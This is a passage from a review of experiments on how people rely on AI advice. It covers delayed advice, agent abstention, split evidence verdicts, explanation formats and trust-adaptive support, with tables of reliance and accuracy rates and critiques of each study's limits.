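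| Disagreements per 100 items: agent right | 4 | 32 |
| Disagreements per 100 items: user right | 19 | 12 |
| Final accuracy at the high-confidence rates | 92.1% | 66.4% |
| Final accuracy at the low-confidence rates | 88.4% | 68.0% |

Lowering the user's confidence raises accuracy on the hard item by 1.6 points because the user accepts more corrections. On the easy item, it lowers accuracy by 3.7 points because nearly all the advice to switch is wrong. If half the items are easy and half are hard, lowering confidence on all of them reduces average accuracy from 79.3% to 78.2%. Lowering it only on the hard items would raise the average to 80.1%, but the system would have to identify which items this user finds hard.

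Other interventions can have the same problem, as the disclaimers and information requests in the experiment by Herse and colleagues did.

### Asking for a decision before showing advice

Many designers ask users to decide before they see the advice, so that they cannot simply copy it. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants judged 40 pairs of faces before seeing any advice, and saw it only if they had disagreed with the agent. They judged another 40 pairs with the agent's answer visible from the start.

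Kokje and colleagues report that delaying the advice reduced underreliance from 5.58% to 4.01% of all trials and overreliance from 2.12% to 0.9%. But the overreliance figure for the delayed condition leaves out another 1.92% of trials, in which participants made the same mistake as the agent and so received no warning. The table includes these trials, with rates calculated from the published percentages.

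| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were wrong, before any advice | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Final answers that were wrong, advice shown at once | 6.0% | 28.3% |
| Final answers that were wrong, advice delayed | 4.3% | 37.6% |

By this measure, delayed advice influenced participants more than immediate advice. With delayed advice, they corrected more mistakes when the agent was right, but when it was wrong, they kept all the mistakes they shared with it and made new ones by switching to its answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between delayed advice (93.2%) and immediate advice (92.3%). The result for wrong advice comes from only nine pairs of faces, although the two conditions differed significantly on those pairs.

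Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-risk work such as passport control, where some scepticism towards the agent is useful. Their results give a reason for caution, because participants in the delayed condition ended up agreeing with more of the agent's mistakes. If the system shows its advice only when it differs from the officer's decision, nothing prompts the officer to recheck a false match that the system also accepted.

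When participants rated their confidence after a disagreement, they were surest of their final decision if they had rejected wrong advice. When they had switched from a wrong answer to a right one, they were no more confident than when they had ended up with a wrong answer. Kokje and colleagues think people become sceptical of contradictory advice once they have formed their own view. Participants who rejected wrong advice may also have been judging easier pairs, which they had got right from the start. The researchers did not collect these ratings when the advice appeared immediately, so they cannot tell whether the delay affected confidence.

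Letting users decide when to see advice did not improve overall accuracy either. In another experiment with 80 people, participants asked for the agent's answer on 26.5% of the pairs. They followed it more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. This helped when the agent was right, but they missed useful advice on pairs where they had not asked for it.

In a third experiment, with 77 people, the agent's answer was always visible and participants could request a score for how similar the two faces were. They requested it on 12.6% of the pairs, and agreed with the agent less often on those pairs. They were also less accurate on them, mainly because they rejected correct advice. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people request advice when they doubt themselves but request the score when they doubt the agent.

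### Agents that sometimes give no advice

An agent can also abstain, or withhold advice on some items. Developers usually want it to abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong, but abstaining may also change how users treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this second effect in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people, who each answered eight questions about personal finance.

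For roughly half of the participants, the agent gave no advice on two randomly chosen questions out of the first six. These participants had read that it would advise only when its input was likely to be useful. The other participants received advice on every question. On the last two questions, the agent recommended a good option that differed from each participant's first choice, and the experimenters counted how often participants switched.

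| | Agent always advised | Agent sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the more and less confident participants, but the fall among the less confident could be due to chance. Self-rated skill is a form of general self-confidence, and participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention. Abstention does not seem to have worked by making people doubt themselves, because their confidence in their first answers to the last two questions did not change.

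Each question had two good options, so switching helped only if the first choice was poor. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was poor, underreliance was 33% after the agent had abstained and 59% when it had always advised. Before the first abstention, the rates were similar in the two groups (39% and 43%). Abstention seems to have kept experts from becoming less willing to take advice, although this comparison uses only 182 answers.

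Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase in switching to a lighter mental burden. Self-rated experts did report less burden when the agent sometimes abstained (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale). But by the paper's own estimate, this reduction accounts for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which switching increased.

All the advice was good, so the experiment could not measure overreliance. If confident users also accept wrong advice more readily, some of the benefit would disappear. A real agent would also abstain mostly on items it finds hard, rather than at random. If users find the same items hard, they would lose its help when they are least confident.

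### Advice split by type of evidence

Users might judge advice better if they could see what it is based on. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI agent gave advice based on photographs and technical details such as mileage. Half the participants saw only its overall verdict, while the others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the details.

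The separate verdicts made people follow the agent more, whether it was right or wrong. Participants followed 74.7% of right advice instead of 69.8%, and rejected 35.8% of wrong advice instead of 41.9%. The agent was right on 75% of the cars, so accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points overall, which was not statistically significant. At the same rates, separate verdicts would lower accuracy with any agent that was right less than about 55% of the time.

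The whole effect came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts differed: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts differed: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The experimenters chose the cars so that the agent was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants still treated agreement as confirmation, and they did not treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement could be a useful clue in a real system, but both verdicts in this experiment came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice.

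Participants saw the advice before giving any answer, so these rates measure how often they agreed with the agent, not how often they changed their answers. The study also used only one task, and participants never learned whether the agent had been right. With feedback, they might have learned that the agent's internal agreement meant little.

### Matching the support to the task

The same kind of support can work well on one task and poorly on another. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten hard visual puzzles and another 80 students ten logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The agent was right on six of the ten items in each task. Some groups saw only the agent's answer, while others also saw further information, such as a written explanation or the probability it gave to each option. The table shows the visual conditions in which students corrected the agent's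 errors least and most often, and all four logic conditions.

| Task and support | Agreed when the agent was right | Found the right answer when the agent was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
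| Logic, expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students working alone were right 24.6% of the time. Every form of AI support at least doubled this, and the differences between the forms were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, AI-written explanations clearly produced the highest accuracy. They also seem to have reduced both errors, which few designs do. Students agreed with right advice more often, and they found the right answer more often when the agent was wrong.

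Explanations may have helped with the logic questions because readers can check each step of a written argument against the question. The highlighted paths in the maze experiments were also easy to check. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check. However, the two tasks also used different AI models, and the probabilities were less informative for the logic questions, where the model often gave wrong answers a probability near 100%. With only 20 students in each condition, the experiments cannot separate these causes.

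Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In the puzzle study with 27 students, the agent's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while average confidence hardly changed. An explanation then raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but accuracy stayed at about 49%.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the system had decided when to use the agent's answer. Their rule accepted that answer when its probability was well above that of the next option, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This would have raised accuracy on the visual puzzles from 60.5% to 69.5%. The final answer would have been right more often when the agent was right (95.0%, up from 75.8%), but less often when the agent was wrong (31.2%, down from 37.5%). The calculation reuses answers from students who had already seen the probabilities, so the rule still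 needs a test with new people.

### Matching the support to the user's trust

The support a user needs may also change during a session as their trust in the AI rises and falls. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise.

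Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the agent give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5 out of 10, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They tried this with doctors and with people answering science questions, first using simulated agents and then a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. The table gives the language model results.

| | No adaptation | Support adapted to trust |
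|---|---|---|
| Underreliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy after disagreements, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Across these moments of low and high trust, the sum of the two error rates fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, so the design did not just replace one error with the other. The way the model produced its counter-arguments may have helped. It solved each question ten times, gave the most common answer, and took any counter-argument from an attempt that reached the other answer. A counter-argument therefore appeared only when the attempts disagreed, which was a sign that the model's answer might be wrong.

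Giving the same support all the time worked less well. In one experiment with a simulated agent, constant explanations increased underreliance among people with low trust, perhaps because they had seen too many convincing explanations for wrong answers.

When trust was high, a ten-second wait before the final decision reduced overreliance on the science questions, but when trust was low, a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not reduce underreliance. Money can also encourage people to be careful, as it did in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

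The trust experiments had small groups, with 30 people per condition for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses. The main comparisons also cover only moments when trust was already low or high. The support could change people's trust, so the people who reached those moments may have differed between conditions.

The design also depends on knowing how much the user trusts the agent. Participants reported their trust after every decision, but a system outside the laboratory may have no such ratings. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the agent's recent accuracy, its stated confidence and other records of the session. Their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust that new participants reported, and none of their methods reliably identified when trust was low or high.
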